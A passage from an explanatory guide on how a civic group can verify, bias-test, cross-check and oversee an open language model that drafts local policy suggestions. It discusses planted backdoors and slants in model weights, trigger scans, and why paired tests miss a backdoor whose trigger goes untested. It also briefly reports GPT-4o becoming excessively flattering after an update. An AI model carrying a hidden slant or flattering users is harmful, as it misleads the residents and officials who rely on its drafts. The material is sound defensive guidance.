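The disagreement depends on how likely sabotage is and how much it would cost, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model helps with 100 decisions a year, and ordinary bias changes two of them at a cost of £50,000 each. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody sabotages the model to win a contract, the expected loss from sabotage is the same when the town overpays for that contract by £10 million. If the chance is one in 10,000, the town would have to overpay by £1 billion for the losses to match.

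For benches and flower beds, ordinary bias is the bigger concern. An attack could become the bigger concern if the town starts using the model for large contracts, or if hundreds of towns use the same weights, because a single successful attack could then affect all of them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such an attack is, so the group can't calculate which risk is greater. It can, however, avoid using the model for the few decisions that would make an attack worthwhile.

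## Testing and running a policy-suggestion service

The civic group can verify signatures, compare its model with the stated parent and rebuild its own adapter, but it probably can't afford to replay the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. It can still run a useful service if it uses the model only for tasks that the completed checks support.

### Matching the checks to the use

The risk of using the model depends mainly on whether somebody would notice a slanted answer before it affects a decision. If the model only helps volunteers search the submissions, a person who doubts the result can read the submissions directly. Drafting options is riskier, because the draft narrows what the council considers. Ranking proposals narrows it further, since busy readers may never get past the first few. When the model advises officials directly, residents don't see the answer.

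Each row of this table adds to the checks in the rows above it. The costs are rough estimates for the group's own model.

| Use | Checks to add | Who can do them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching submissions | Verify the signed files; run 50 searches with known answers | One volunteer | An afternoon |
| Drafting options | Compare the model with its stated parent; rebuild the adapter; run paired tests; check the served model every month | Two or three volunteers, one of whom can program | 60 hours, then a day a month; under £100 for GPUs |
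| Ranking proposals | Scan for triggers; test with balanced submissions; have people rank a sample first; compare a second model | The volunteers and an outside statistician | Several weeks; £1,000 to £5,000 |
| Advising officials directly | Verify every answer by replay or protected hardware; commission an audit for concealed objectives; obtain evidence of how the developer trained the model | Specialist auditors, with the developer's help | Months; £50,000 or more |

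The group first decides how it wants to use the model, then works through the checks for that use. If it can't finish a check, it can restrict the model to the use in the row above, or have people do the part of the work that the check would have protected. For example, if the group can't complete a trigger scan, the model could describe each proposal and residents could rank them. The group should publish a list of the checks it skipped, and repeat the checks that take little effort whenever the weights, the prompt or the host changes.

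Nobody can complete the last row for most open models, because their developers haven't released what an auditor would need to replay the training. A cautious town would therefore not let such a model advise officials without public scrutiny.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, volunteers change one detail of a request, such as a party, company, region or language, and compare the two suggestions. The detail must be irrelevant to the merits of the request. Changing the region is a fair test for a request about library hours but not for one about drains, because drains may matter more in a district that floods. Changing the language also requires careful translation, since a difference in politeness alone might change the suggestion.

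For example, the volunteers could write 400 different requests, each asking whether the council should accept a company's offer to run some local service. They send every request twice, in separate conversations, once with company A's name and once with company B's. They use the public website's prompt and settings. Somebody then hides the names, and a reader records whether each draft supports the offer:

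| | Supports B's offer | Doesn't support B's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Supports A's offer | 210 | 52 |
| Doesn't support A's offer | 28 | 110 |

In 320 pairs the name made no difference to the result. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 80. If the model had no preference, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from 40–40:

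*z* = (52 − 28) / √(52 + 28) ≈ 2.7

The p-value is about 0.007, so 80 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about seven times in 1,000. The model supported A's offers in 65.5% of requests and B's in 59.5%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10).

This is good evidence of a preference for A in requests like these, but it doesn't show where the preference came from. Somebody may have planted it, or the training texts may have contained more praise for A. Running the same test on the parent model would show whether the preference was already in the downloaded model or came from the volunteers' adapter.

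A 60–60 split would give a *z* of zero even though 120 pairs differed. The volunteers should therefore also send some identical requests twice. If those answers differ just as often, the cause is random variation, not the name.

Smaller slants take much larger tests to detect. If one pair in five differs, detecting a true preference of 6 points with 80% probability takes about 430 pairs, while a preference of 2 points takes about 3,900. Reading the 7,800 drafts in those 3,900 pairs at two minutes each would take 260 hours, so a group of volunteers can easily miss a 2-point slant.

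### Testing many names, and what the pairs leave out

Five parties make ten pairs to compare, and adding a few companies, regions and languages could bring the total to 20 tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 independent tests, a model with no preferences would have a 64% chance of failing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025, and the result for A and B would not meet that stricter threshold.

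Whether that matters depends on when the volunteers chose the comparison. If they had planned to test only A against B, because both companies were bidding for a contract, 0.007 would be strong evidence. If they picked this comparison because its result was the lowest of 20, the evidence would be weak, since chance alone would produce a result that low about 14% of the time. In that case they should write 400 new requests and use them to test only A against B.

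A program can replace the human reader, but the results then depend on how that program judges. Anthropic tests its Claude models with thousands of paired prompts that approach a topic from opposing political perspectives, and other models grade the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that two graders disagreed about what counts as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not engage with the request. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company as acknowledging that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. The civic group should therefore write down what it will count as support before anyone reads the drafts.

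The developers' results can't replace the group's own test either. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* notes that bias can vary across languages and cultures, and its evaluation excludes answers that use web search. If the civic website adds retrieved documents to the prompt, the volunteers have to test it with retrieval switched on.

Swapping two parties can also miss a bias against positions between them, since a model could treat both parties identically and still leave out compromises. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles to summarize. Centrist content made up between 4.1% and 22.3% of the summaries, depending on the model, instead of a third. The volunteers can check for this by inventing 30 submissions for keeping the parking, 30 for trees and 30 for a mixture, then counting what the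 summary keeps from each group.

Paired tests also can't reveal a backdoor if none of the requests contain its trigger, because both versions of each request will get a clean answer. A passed test therefore applies only to the names and kinds of request that the volunteers tried.

### A second model as a cross-check

Another way to look for omissions is to send the same submissions to a second model and compare. Its value depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model omits a particular concern from 10% of its summaries. If their errors were independent, both would omit it from only 1%, and the second model would catch 90% of the first one's omissions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, both omit it from

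0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6%

The second model then catches only 54%.

Correlations of about this size are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A group that chooses its second model by quality may therefore get one that shares more of the first model's errors.

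Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Adding models hardly helps, since *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models on similar tasks were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

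Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies to forecast 568 events and found a higher average error correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have a correlation of 1. The result fits the others, but 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common.

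Models with separate ancestry can still make the same errors. They may start from different random numbers but learn from much the same websites, or from text by the same older model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that choosing a different model family did not consistently give different errors. But shared ancestry is worse. Two models trained for the study from the same base with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A second fine-tune of the group's own base would therefore be a poor cross-check.

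These experiments used questions with an accepted answer, which many policy questions lack, so shared errors may be more or less common in drafts about a market square. The models could plausibly share a slant too, since they learn from similar text, but we can't tell how often from error rates on logic questions.

Cross-checking one developer's model against another's is probably more useful against sabotage than against ordinary bias. An attacker who plants a backdoor in one developer's weights doesn't affect the other developer's model, unless that model trained on the same poisoned web pages or on the first model's answers.

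Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded many correct answers that a person comparing the models could have investigated. The civic group should investigate disagreements about policy options in the same way. If one model suggests a weekly market and the other doesn't, a volunteer goes back to the submissions to see how many people asked for it. When the two models agree, the volunteer should still read a random sample of the submissions.

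The group can also choose its second model for difference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models with an ordinary file compressor. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves space. Where *C* is the compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

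(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

For texts that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 together, the distance is (800 − 400)/500 = 0.8. Tieman and Markou corrected the distances for how often each character appears. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models to 0.086 among the most different. The relationship is too weak to predict how a particular pair will behave, but the method needs only the models' answers. Li, Yu and Li also found that replacing one or two of the strongest models in a panel with weaker but less similar ones could improve both its diversity and accuracy.

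### How well people catch slanted drafts

Having a person review a model's drafts before a decision helps only if that person changes the bad ones. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write a paragraph about a political proposal. A model then wrote another paragraph for each person, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own 63% of the time.

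Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were model-assisted thought the writers of those paragraphs held more extreme opinions. Most writers had said they wouldn't want that. Warning a new group of writers about such distortions didn't make them edit more. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never produced significant distortions in opposite directions, so switching between them would not have cancelled the effect.

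The writers were taking part in an online study, so people with more at stake may check more carefully than they did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. It counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that didn't. Those four, and the three that found only weak evidence of it, all involved experts doing tasks from their own work. An official who knows the market square may therefore catch more mistakes than a stranger would.

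Even a careful official reviews drafts less well under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected a system's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. If officials can accept a draft with one click but must write an explanation to change it, the group should expect few changes. The group could require a short reason for both.

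The group can test how often its reviewers notice omissions by removing a popular option from each of 20 drafts and mixing these with the other drafts under review. If reviewers notice eight of the 20, they are probably missing more than half of such omissions. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, and someone must remove the altered drafts before publication.

### Limiting the harm from a bad model

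It is best for people to write first. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the average distortion was about 10 points on a 100-point scale when the model received only bullet points, and 5 to 6 when it received the person's full paragraph. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason. People who write with a model's suggestions spend less effort finding their own ideas and more evaluating the model's. If a volunteer lists options for the square before opening the model's draft, the model can add options but can't keep the volunteer's own off the list.

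An AI's suggestions can still sway people who have written down their own first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI program's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed theirs about a third of the time. The volunteer's original list should therefore stay in the file, so that others can see what was later removed.

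If each sentence of a summary links to the original submission behind it, readers can easily check whether the submission supports the claim. They can't find omissions this way, because a missing point has no sentence to link from. The group should therefore also list every submission that the summary doesn't cite. If the summary cites 160 of the 200 submissions about the square, a volunteer can read the other 40 in an hour or two.

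A right of challenge lets residents check how the model classified their own submissions, since they are the people best able to spot a mistake. Each resident receives a note showing the classification and has, say, two weeks to object. Somebody who didn't prepare the summary must answer the objection before the council decides. The wheelchair user whose remark about disabled bays ended up under "other comments" would find out in time to object. This works less well for people who don't read the note or whose own chatbot removed the point before they sent it, so the council still needs public meetings and other ways to hear from them.

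### What the law requires of public bodies

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that legal regimes rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Ideas for a market square don't have such an effect, but an automatic ranking of tenants for urgent repairs might.

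Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and influencing how people vote. The list doesn't include summarizing consultations or drafting local policy, so Article 14 may not apply to a service like the civic group's.

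British public bodies' existing duties still apply whatever tools they use. In a 2014 case against Haringey council, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the rule that a body must conscientiously take consultation responses into account. A council that read only a model's summary of the responses could have trouble showing it had done so if the summary left out a major objection.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it hadn't done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy didn't relieve the police of that duty. A council using a model with undisclosed training data should expect the same duty to apply, and paired tests are one way to show that it looked for bias.

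Since February 2024, the UK government has required its central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The DSIT record for Consult is one of these. Local councils don't have to publish them, but the civic group's council could adopt the format. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a year to introduce testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI.

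### The record to publish with each suggestion

A general notice that the council uses AI wouldn't let a resident check a particular suggestion. Each one needs its own record:

- **Model:** the hash of the exact file that wrote the draft, with the hashes of its parent and adapter.
- **Prompt:** the complete system prompt, the chat template and the request, without private details.
- **Settings:** the temperature, seed, software version and type of processor.
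- **Sources:** the submissions and retrieved passages that the model received, and the submissions that the draft doesn't cite.
- **Human edits:** the model's first draft next to the published text, with the role of each person who changed it.
- **Known gaps:** for example, "The developer has not released the training data. Our trigger scan can't detect slants without a trigger. We last checked the host on 3 October."

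The final item is easy to leave out because it makes the service look less reliable. Readers learn more from it than from a long list of passed checks, because it shows which explanations for an odd suggestion the group has not ruled out.

If a request contains private details, the group can publish a shortened version along with a hash of the original. An auditor with permission to see the original can then check it against the hash. If the original is short, somebody could work out what it says by hashing likely messages and comparing the results. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing, and keeping that number with the original, prevents this.

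If a model later turns out to be biased, auditors can use the signed claims about it to trace its lineage and look for the data or step responsible, as CoSAI points out. The group should sign each record on the day it publishes the suggestion. Otherwise, someone could rewrite an awkward entry after a complaint.

### When a check fails

The response should fit the failure. If the host's files have the wrong hash, the group should switch the model off at once, because it no longer knows what is running. An uneven paired test may be due to chance, so the group could suspend only the affected use, such as comparing bids, while it repeats the test. Once it confirms a serious failure, it should take the following steps:

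1. **Stop.** The group takes the model offline and has volunteers handle urgent requests. An earlier version is a safe replacement only if it doesn't have the same fault, which it will if the fault is in the parent.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone reinstalls anything, two people copy the weights, adapter, prompts, logs and published records, then hash and sign the copies. The group restricts access to them because they contain residents' messages.
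3. **Find the affected suggestions.** These include everything since the last check that would have revealed the fault. At 50,000 drafts a year, a month between checks leaves about 4,200. If no earlier check could have revealed it, the group has to go back to the version's first day.
4. **Rerun them on another model.** The second model should have a different parent. Volunteers compare the old and new suggestions, beginning with decisions that the council hasn't yet made. If the two models agree, that isn't enough to clear an important suggestion, so a person also reads the submissions behind it.
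5. **Tell the people who relied on them.** The group writes to the residents, officials and councillors who received affected suggestions. It explains what went wrong, which suggestions it has rerun and what it still doesn't know.

The group should also warn the publisher and other users of the same weights, because nobody can recall an open model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned users to an earlier version. It couldn't have done that for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. A town that downloaded a faulty open model will keep running it until somebody there hears about the problem and acts.

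The group should send the notice without waiting to learn whether the fault is sabotage or an honest mistake. If the group finds the fault on Tuesday and the council is due to vote about the market square on Thursday, a short message that day lets councillors postpone the vote or read the 200 submissions themselves.
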